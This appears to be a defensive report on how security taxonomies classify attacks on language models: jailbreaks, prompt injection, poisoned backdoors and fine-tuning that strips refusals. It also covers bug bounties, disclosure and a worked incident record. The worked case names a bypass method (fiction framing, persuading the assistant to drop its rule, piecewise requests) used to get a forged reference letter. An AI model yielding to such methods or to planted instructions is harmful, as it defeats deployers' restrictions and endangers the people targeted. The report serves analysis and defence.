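ATLAS has no single heading for attacks on an owner's restrictions. A backdoor that disables refusals goes under Poison Training Data, along with poisoning that only makes a model produce gibberish. Anyone counting all the attacks that defeated a refusal would have to read the individual records.

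MITRE has also widened its definition of a jailbreak, which used to be a carefully written prompt injection. In June 2025, Trend Micro's Japanese guide to ATLAS, *MITRE ATLASとは何か*, summarised the entry as getting round the controls, restrictions and guardrails on a language model. The current entry also covers changes to the model's parameters, such as fine-tuning it to reduce refusals, editing particular parts of it or adding small trained modules called adapters. The definition is now much closer to NIST's misuse class, but NIST uses "jailbreak" only for prompts, so in an incident report the word could refer to a typed request or a retrained model.

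MITRE's description still doesn't match misuse exactly. It refers to a model's safety behaviours and guardrails without mentioning an owner, so the question of whose restrictions a downloader removes doesn't arise. But a shop's instruction that its assistant discuss only the shop's products is not obviously a safety behaviour, so bypassing it fits NIST's definition better. MITRE also says that attackers can change parameters directly only if the model is open-source or they have full access to it. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has neither an open-source model nor full access, although NIST counts that customer as having model control.

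D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, matches attacks with defences through the "artifacts" that both affect, such as files or network traffic. It includes the ATLAS entries for jailbreaks and prompt crafting but has no artifacts for either, so readers cannot yet use those ATLAS codes to find defences in D3FEND.

### A jailbreak as a risk to an application

OWASP writes its list for developers, software architects and security managers who need to know an application's most critical risks. It therefore groups attacks by what a development team has to protect, regardless of who the attacker is.

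Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, reports that OWASP defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a type of direct injection meant to make the model violate its safety protocols. NIST's 2025 glossary defines the two separately, so a forbidden request in a rare language can be a jailbreak without being an injection, whereas under OWASP's definition it is both.

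OWASP's category also includes indirect injection, so LLM01:2026, like NIST's old abuse class, covers both customers who attack a chatbot and people who attack customers through it. Grouping these attacks together does highlight their common cause, which is that the model reads instructions and data as a single stream of text. Respan adds that planted instructions can enter an assistant's long-term memory and affect every later session that reads from it.

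The two organisations also differ on system prompts. NIST classifies it as misuse when a user deliberately talks a model out of following its system prompt. According to Respan, OWASP's position is that nobody should use a system prompt as a security control. Both can be correct, since NIST is classifying what the user did and OWASP is pointing out a fault in the owner's design.

A jailbroken agent may also fall under Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026), which covers harmful actions that an application permits when its model goes wrong for any reason. Respan lists the causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without approval. For example, a user might jailbreak an email assistant that can delete messages but only needs to read them. The jailbreak is misuse, while the unnecessary permission that makes it more dangerous is excessive agency. Removing that permission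 would limit the damage even if the jailbreak still worked.

The agentic list uses "misuse" in another sense. Its second entry, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, concerns agents that use legitimate tools in harmful ways. An outsider can cause this by planting instructions, without anyone bypassing limits on what users may do, so the entry overlaps only partly with NIST's class.

### What changed in OWASP's 2026 list

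The most relevant change is that OWASP expanded Data and Model Poisoning in 2026 to include what it calls fine-tuning subversion. Respan describes this as using the tuning process to strip safety behaviour or install triggers. OWASP now has a clear category for an attack that has no method code in NIST's index. But the category also covers an outsider who poisons a company's data, so its code does not show whether the attacker or the victim controlled the training.

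OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so an entry's number can change between editions. Poisoning was LLM03 in the 2023 edition, LLM04 in 2025 and LLM05 in 2026. A record that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous, because that number referred to Excessive Agency in 2025 and refers to Unbounded Consumption in 2026, which covers attacks that run up excessive computing costs.

OWASP also changed how it ranks the risks. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a software security company, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and had enough detail to classify 6,639 of them, or 86%. These data counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for three-quarters. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used only incidents.

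OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that developers work so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the way people label incidents could also lower the count. If a planted email causes an assistant to reveal private messages, one person might record the incident as prompt injection and another as disclosure. The low count is therefore weak evidence about how often attackers use prompt injection, and weaker evidence about jailbreaks, which are only part of that category.

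OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, part of a separate guide called the AI Exchange, divides threats partly by when they arise, with one chapter for threats through input and another for threats during development. This puts jailbreaks and backdoors planted by poisoning in different chapters. An attacker's fine-tuning of a downloaded model is harder to place, because it is a form of development that begins after the original developer has finished.

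### Weaknesses and individual flaws

CWE helps developers recognise and remove types of mistake before anyone exploits them. CWE-1427 describes software that builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. This description fits a jailbreak that overrides a system prompt better than one that hides a request in a cipher that safety training did not cover. In the cipher case, the software may have built the prompt properly, and the weakness is in the model's training.

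A weakness code is most useful when developers know how to fix the weakness. For SQL injection, they can use parameterised queries, which keep database commands separate from user input. Respan reports OWASP's view that prompts have no clean equivalent. Developers can therefore reduce the weakness described in CWE-1427, but they do not yet know how to eliminate it.

The backdoor resembles a much older entry, CWE-510, which covers hidden code that lets someone past the normal security checks when it receives a special input. A trigger phrase works much like that input. But a backdoored model need not contain any hidden code that a programmer could find and delete, because training has spread the behaviour through its parameters.

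The fine-tuning attack has no close match in the other taxonomies, because developers release open-weight models partly so that other people can train them. The ease of removing refusals might count as a weakness, but all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested had it, so it is better explained by the technology than by a mistake in any one model.

A CVE number is narrower still, since it lets different companies confirm that they are discussing the same flaw in the same product. Whether a particular jailbreak can receive one depends on reporting practice.

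CWE and CVE describe flaws that exist whether or not anyone attacks, while misuse requires a person who sets out to get around a restriction. A flaw would have the same CWE record whether an honest tester or a spy exploited it, which is an advantage for the engineer repairing it.

### Harms and duties

Harm-based schemes are for people who want to know how AI is affecting society. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database. MIT wants to make it easier to find patterns, compare reports from different sources and explain trends to policymakers. The tracker's domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

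Under this scheme, a scam message goes in the domain for malicious actors whether the scammer jailbroke a chatbot or asked it for an ordinary email. Such a scheme can therefore cover harmful uses that NIST's misuse class leaves out because they don't require bypassing a model's restrictions. A harmless jailbreak could fit MIT's subdomain for security attacks but may never produce an incident report.

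MIT also has a causal taxonomy, which records whether someone caused the harm intentionally and at what stage in the system's life. It can help distinguish a backdoor planted before release from a jailbreak after release. It does not record whether the owner had set a restriction, so a scammer who bypassed a restriction could get the same labels as one who faced none.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also classifies "malicious use" as a type of harm, and it treats jailbreaks mainly as a reason that safeguards fail. Its categories help a government compare fraud with cyberattacks or biological threats, but they are less useful to an engineer, who needs to know whether the attacker used a prompt or changed the model.

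ETSI, a European standards organisation, sorts attacks by what companies should do about them. It published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223 in April 2025 and later developed them into the European standard EN 304 223. The requirements follow a system's life from design to retirement, so one attack can concern several of them. For the poisoned backdoor, a company might have to consider where it got its data, how it tested the model and how it monitored the system. The requirements show who should have acted at each stage, but not what the attacker wanted.

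### One case translated in both directions

Suppose a criminal fine-tunes a company's hosted model to comply with harmful requests only when they contain a trigger, as Qi and colleagues did in an experiment. NIST's taxonomy would classify the attacker's objective as misuse (NISTAML.04) and the attacker's capability as model control. OWASP's 2026 list would classify the same attack as Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026).

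The OWASP code correctly points to the training process, but it doesn't record that the customer chose the data and wanted the altered model. The same code would apply if the customer were an innocent company and an outsider had planted the trigger.

Translating LLM05:2026 back into NIST's terms is harder. NIST's index for generative AI contains four codes for kinds of poisoning, which appear in six places:

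| NIST code | Headings under which it appears |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | Integrity |
| Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Supply chain attacks |

None of these places is under misuse. Someone with only the OWASP code and a description of the trigger would probably choose backdoor poisoning and then have to file the case under integrity or privacy. That would make a customer's attack on the provider's restrictions look like an attack that harms the customer.

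A case first recorded under OWASP's list loses different information when it is translated into NIST's index and back. Suppose a web page makes someone's shopping agent buy unwanted goods, and an investigator records only LLM01:2026. NIST's index has two codes for prompt injection, which appear in seven places in total. To choose one, the investigator has to find out who wrote the instructions and what they made the agent do. This case belongs under integrity, as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). Translating that entry back gives LLM01:2026 again but drops the integrity objective.

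More careful mapping cannot reconcile the taxonomies, because each omits facts that another requires. Even within NIST's index for generative AI, 13 attack codes appear in 20 places, because four of the attacks serve more than one objective. The index also lists supply chain attacks beside its four objectives, although a supply chain is a route for an attack, not an objective.

### Published crosswalks

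Few companies can use a single scheme for everything, so organisations publish crosswalks, which are tables that match entries in one scheme with entries in another. OWASP used to link each entry to other frameworks. For example, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, a Japanese translation of the 2025 entry, links to ATLAS technique AML.T0018 under the name "Backdoor ML Model". MITRE has since renamed that technique "Manipulate AI Model", so readers who follow the link find a broader category than the one OWASP cited.

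The 2026 edition instead has one appendix that maps all ten risks to specified versions of nine frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's attack taxonomy. Even this appendix therefore doesn't officially map NISTAML.04 to any of the ten risks.

In September, OWASP published a larger resource, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). The crosswalk maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ones from NIST, MITRE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It can help a company find a safeguard for a known risk, but deciding whether an incident was misuse is a different task.

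In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, using the OWASP categories as a starting point for reading each case. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap. ATLAS had few cases for some OWASP categories, some vulnerabilities were specific to particular types of data, and OWASP did not cover attackers' preparations.

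The last gap, OWASP's lack of a category for preparation, exists because the schemes classify different things. ATLAS already covers an attacker who practises jailbreaks on a private copy of a model, but that attacker has not yet done anything to the application that OWASP's list is meant to protect. Adding an OWASP category for preparation would make the schemes easier to match but would give most developers nothing to fix.

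### Whether classifiers agree

Two people using the same scheme may classify the same incident differently. MIT tested this by asking two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to classify ten incidents independently. The sample included one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers could use only the incident reports.

For ratings with a natural order, such as the severity of harm, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

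κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of cases that one reviewer rated i and the other rated j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Because the weight is the square of the difference, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The reviewers' agreement scores were 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act, meaning that their weighted disagreement was 69% and 44% of the level expected by chance. MIT calls the first score fair agreement and the second moderate. Both scores are imprecise, especially the second, which rests on only ten ratings.

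MIT then compared eight language models with the labels the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. On the EU AI Act levels, four of the models scored below zero. MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 examine the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With these clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the human reviewers on all five taxonomies MIT tested. But MIT used the same ten incidents to improve and test the instructions, so the result may not hold for new cases. MIT plans to reserve other human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

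Across three runs on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. Consistent answers make records easier to compare, but they can still be wrong.

Neither MIT nor Ogbanufe and Agrawal measured agreement on NIST's misuse class. Agreement might be lower for incidents known only from news reports than for those where investigators have the system's logs and settings.

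Some disagreement also comes from forcing each incident into one category. MIT's models had to choose a single domain, even for an incident that involved both a security attack and fraud. MIT suggests scoring the relevance of every domain instead, so that a record could include both a jailbreak and the scam it led to.

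## What the classification changes in testing, reporting and repair

A jailbreak, a planted backdoor and a retrained model can all produce the same forbidden text, but different people control the parts that failed. Classifying an attack as misuse is therefore not enough to identify who can repair the weakness.

### Who can repair each route

| Route | Who can act | What they can do | What remains |
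|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that overrides the system prompt | Deployer | Enforce the rule with a filter or the application's permissions | The model still reads instructions and data as one text |
| Prompt that gets past trained refusals | Developer | Retrain the model or improve its filters | Wordings nobody has tried |
| Poisoned training data | Data supplier and developer | Clean the dataset; retrain or replace the model | Models that already learned from the data |
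| Fine-tuning through a hosted service | Provider | Withdraw the altered model and tighten screening | Answers the customer already has |
| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | Nobody, for existing copies | The developer can change the next release | Every copy already downloaded |

Deployers often receive reports about weaknesses they can't repair. If a jailbreak gets past a rented model's trained refusals, the deployer can add a filter to its own product, but it should also tell the developer, because other products built on the model have the same weakness. Developers also receive reports about problems that aren't in the model, such as a student getting a shop's assistant to do chemistry homework.

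A data supplier who deletes poisoned pages protects only future models. The developer still has to work out which existing models were trained on the poisoned version of the dataset, which requires good records. Further safety training may suppress a backdoor without erasing it, so replacing the model is safer, though much more expensive.

Once a model's weights are public, any remaining defence is outside the model. For example, an email provider can still block scam messages that an altered copy writes. The incident record should state that no repair exists, so nobody waits for one from the developer.

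### Why success rates from different routes do not compare

Researchers report attack success rates for all three routes, but the attackers start with different access. A jailbreak rate is usually measured for an attacker who can only send queries. A backdoor rate is measured on requests that contain the trigger, sent to a model that researchers have already poisoned, and a fine-tuning rate is measured on a model that the attacker has already retrained. The last two rates don't measure how hard it is to poison or retrain the model.

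For an outsider who poisons web pages, the overall chance of success is roughly

P(poison enters the data) × P(backdoor survives later training) × P(model complies when it sees the trigger).

Souly and colleagues' 96% success rate, from a model they fine-tuned on poisoned data, measures only the last factor. With made-up values of 10% and 5% for the other two factors, the overall chance would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.96, or about 0.5%. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time would be more useful to someone who can try it repeatedly.

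Averaging the success rates of jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks produces a number that describes neither. Suppose a hosted model gives forbidden answers to 2% of jailbreak attempts, and to 90% of harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes it. The average would be 46%. If the provider closed its fine-tuning service, the average would drop to 2%, although the model would be no harder to jailbreak.

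Results for a single route can also be hard to compare. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* presents two results for Anthropic's filters as tests of the same "shield". No human tester got answers to more than five of ten questions, and 4.4% of machine-generated prompts succeeded. The first result is an upper limit on what people achieved over many hours against the earlier prototype, while the second is the success rate of single prompts.

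A test report should give a separate result for each route, along with the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the rule for judging success. An owner who wants a single figure for a particular attacker should use the result for the weakest route open to that attacker, not an average.

### Which bug bounties accept jailbreaks

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but a researcher's chance of payment for reporting misuse may depend on the method of attack. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while six accepted data poisoning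 and one excluded it.

Google (2023) decided which attacks were in scope by who the victim was. A jailbreak in the attacker's own session was out of scope, but a prompt injection that affected a victim's account could qualify. Google's newer reward programme for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google treats these as content problems and wants them reported through the feedback tools in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

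Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had updated its AI rules more often than any other company, mostly to refine how it grades and pays for reports. It is the least clear of the four companies about jailbreaks, so a researcher should check the current table before assuming that a jailbreak qualifies.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security flaws, but excluded jailbreaks. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. It runs a separate, private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology, and in July OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000. In an earlier round, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that got a new chat to answer all five test questions without triggering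 moderation.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak in biology that gets past the company's filters, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. People outside the programme can report such jailbreaks through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Conventional security flaws go through a different channel.

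OpenAI and Anthropic pay for rare jailbreaks that unlock a whole dangerous subject, but their standing programmes offer little for one that produces something like a forged letter. The system's owner should still record the second kind as an attack, because a bounty's scope covers only what the company will pay for.

OpenAI's public programme accepts reports of hijacked agents if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule makes reports easier to check, but less reliable attacks can still be dangerous. Someone who emailed an injection with a 10% success rate to 1,000 people would hijack about 100 agents.

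### Secrecy after a report

Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to publish any jailbreak, even one the company has resolved. Software flaws usually become public sooner. Anthropic's disclosure deadline for serious flaws will fall to 30 days in 2027, partly because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

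One reason to treat jailbreaks differently from software flaws is that customers can install a patch for a software flaw, but a published jailbreak may work on other companies' models, whose users can do nothing to protect themselves. Secrecy also has drawbacks, because those other companies may never learn that they share the weakness, and outsiders can't check whether a "resolved" jailbreak still works. Rediscovery by other people is as much a problem for jailbreaks as for software flaws.

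### Whether jailbreaks receive CVE numbers

Jailbreaks usually do not receive CVE numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, CVE policy requires a weakness that violates a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Misuse violates the owner's control over how people use a system, which is not one of those three properties.

Vulnerability reporting systems are a poor fit for misuse. For example, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT violate OpenAI's policy by writing about the subjects of a picture. The advisory rates the severity of the bypass at 6.5 out of 10 but leaves the CVE field empty. The score records a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, apparently because the scoring system had no better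 category for a broken restriction.

Other organisations use their own identifiers. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, gave the number VU#733789 to the jailbreak described in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Three months later it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a single notice covering several companies' products. AVID, a database of AI flaws, lists a jailbreak that worked on several models under the identifier AVID-2026-R0059 and labels it a "measurement".

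The same database includes CVE-2025-32018, a flaw in the programming tool Cursor. A prompt injection hidden in documentation could make Cursor's agent write files where it should not. The attack began with a prompt, but the flaw was in software that its developer could patch, so a CVE number made sense.

### What NIST asked about its vulnerability database

NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity scores and affected products to CVE records. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to do this for every record. CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post on the blog of disclose.io, a project that promotes vulnerability disclosure.

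On 12 August NIST published a request for comment on modernising the National Vulnerability Database, with a deadline of 13 October. The request contained 30 questions (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) summarises them. NIST asked which tasks AI could automate and which needed human review, how AI could help rank risks, and how to catch faulty repairs written by AI. It also asked whether existing identifiers, product names and severity scores were still adequate.

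Most of these questions are about using AI to handle flaws in ordinary software. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* likewise describes AI as a tool that can help both attackers and defenders. The question about identifiers and scores comes closest to covering jailbreaks, because a respondent could answer it by proposing a way to record them. Another question about connecting the database with disclosure programmes could matter to companies that receive reports of jailbreaks and software flaws through separate channels.

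Using AI to fill in missing details could also expose the database to prompt injection. The disclose.io post points out that attackers can influence the wording of CVE descriptions, so a model that reads them could follow instructions planted there.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

A jailbreak is arguably a vulnerability because it defeats a protection the owner built and may rely on. A public record of the jailbreak lets other companies test for it and researchers check whether it returns. This can be useful because jailbreaks can affect several companies at once, as the two techniques in CERT/CC's notice did.

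According to Piao and colleagues, Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason holds for rude jokes but not for weapons instructions, which can hurt people who have never used the chatbot. OpenAI similarly states in its policy that it cannot fix some AI problems directly. That is a good reason not to promise a patch, but owners can still reduce weaknesses they cannot eliminate.

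NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is working as designed and that the application around it should have caught the hostile prompt. This is less convincing when the developer trained the model to refuse, because refusal was then part of the design. NVIDIA's better argument is that a CVE number should help people find and fix a flaw in a particular product. The owner of a hosted model can repair it centrally, so customers have no patch to install. A CVE number for models in general might add nothing to the known fact that they can be jailbroken.

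NVIDIA makes a possible exception for deliberately backdoored weights. People can identify a specific backdoored file and stop using it, even if they can't repair it. A backdoor that disables refusals is therefore a better candidate for a CVE number than an ordinary jailbreak, although an attacker can use either to get round the same refusals.

Some jailbreaks also exploit abilities that the owner wants to keep. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompts in the disputed Fable jailbreak worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that removing the model's ability to do that work would make it worse at fixing bugs. OpenAI raised a similar trade-off in a statement that Christopher Cullen included in CERT/CC's first notice, saying it was trying to make its models more robust while keeping them useful.

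On balance, "vulnerability" is a reasonable name for a repeatable way to bypass a safeguard, but most jailbreaks don't fit the CVE system well. An owner can track them under its own identifiers without settling whether to call them vulnerabilities.

### A worked report

In an invented case, a letting agency offers its tenants an assistant built on a hosted model. The system prompt forbids it to write letters in another person's name, and a filter checks each answer for such letters. A tenant who works in security finds that the assistant will forge a landlord's reference if the user presents the task as fiction, persuades it to set the rule aside and asks for the letter in pieces. The tenant reports this without using the letter.

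The agency's security team first sends the plain request in 40 new conversations, and the assistant refuses every time. The team then tries the tenant's method in another 40 conversations, and it works in 14. Finally, the team sends the plain request to the model without the agency's system prompt or filter, and the model writes the letter. The developer had therefore set no restriction on such letters, so the agency has to make the repair.

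Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. The agency's record also includes the information its staff need to make the repair.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Misuse |
| Capability | Query access through an ordinary tenant's account |
| Knowledge | Black-box: the tenant saw only the assistant's answers |
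| Life cycle stage | Deployment |
| Restriction bypassed | The system prompt's rule against writing in another person's name, and the filter that enforces it |
| Identifiers | NISTAML.04 with NISTAML.018; ATLAS AML.T0054; OWASP LLM01:2026; CWE-1427; no CVE number |
| Responsible party | The agency, as deployer |
| Evidence | Logs of all the conversations; versions of the model, system prompt and filter; 14 successes in 40 attempts, against none in 40 for the plain request |
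| Retest | First repair failed; second repair passed, with limits |
| Known harm | None |

The agency's first repair makes the filter read the whole conversation. The tenant's original prompts now fail in all 40 attempts, but a colleague who writes new versions succeeds in 9 out of 60, so the report stays open.

For the second repair, the agency retrains the filter on a wider range of examples. Someone who has not seen those examples writes 200 new versions, and none works. The team also tries 200 ordinary requests for letters. The assistant wrongly refuses five, up from two before the repairs, and the agency accepts the increase.

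Even 200 failures do not prove that the method no longer works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of 200 failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1.5%, so the test cannot confidently rule out a 1.5% success rate. At that rate, an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The agency therefore locks letter-writing for any tenant after five blocked requests, which reduces the chance to about 7%. New accounts require a tenancy number, so attackers can't easily start again.

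The agency closes the report as "mitigated", not "fixed", and schedules a retest for whenever the model, system prompt or filter changes. It stores the prompts where only the testers can read them and tells the tenant the result.

### Common errors in classification

Some owners count policy breaches as attacks. In their records, the "restriction bypassed" field is empty or lists only the terms of service, and the logs show that the model answered a plain request on the first try. A filter team may then spend weeks looking for a bypass that never happened. The owner should instead decide whether to add a restriction.

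When a hijacking of an agent is misfiled as a jailbreak, the error is easy to spot if the logs include everything the agent read. They show that the user asked for something ordinary and that the hostile instructions came from a web page or an email. The usual sign of the error is a proposal to ban the user, who is the victim. Stronger refusals may not help, because the agent's action, such as forwarding a message, could be harmless in another context. The repair should limit what outside text can make the agent do.

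Another error is to call a flaw fixed because one prompt no longer works. The retest field then lists only the original prompt, often run just once. The letting agency would have made this mistake if it had stopped after its first repair.

A company can also close a report without a lasting repair. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. The researcher later tried one of them, Inception, which CERT/CC had described publicly in April 2025, and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. This is the researcher's account, and "resolved" may have meant only that Anthropic had closed the report, or an earlier repair may not have carried over to a newer model. Rerunning the old prompts after each release would catch either problem, but not new versions of the attack.

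Owners also record the harm but not the route, in entries such as "chatbot wrote a phishing email". The capability field is blank, and whoever fills in the responsible party has to guess. Suppose a company has 30 such entries, and its logs show that 25 came from plain requests and five from jailbreaks. Better protection against jailbreaks could have stopped at most five of those emails. If the company deletes the logs before anyone records the routes, it can no longer tell how many emails came from jailbreaks.
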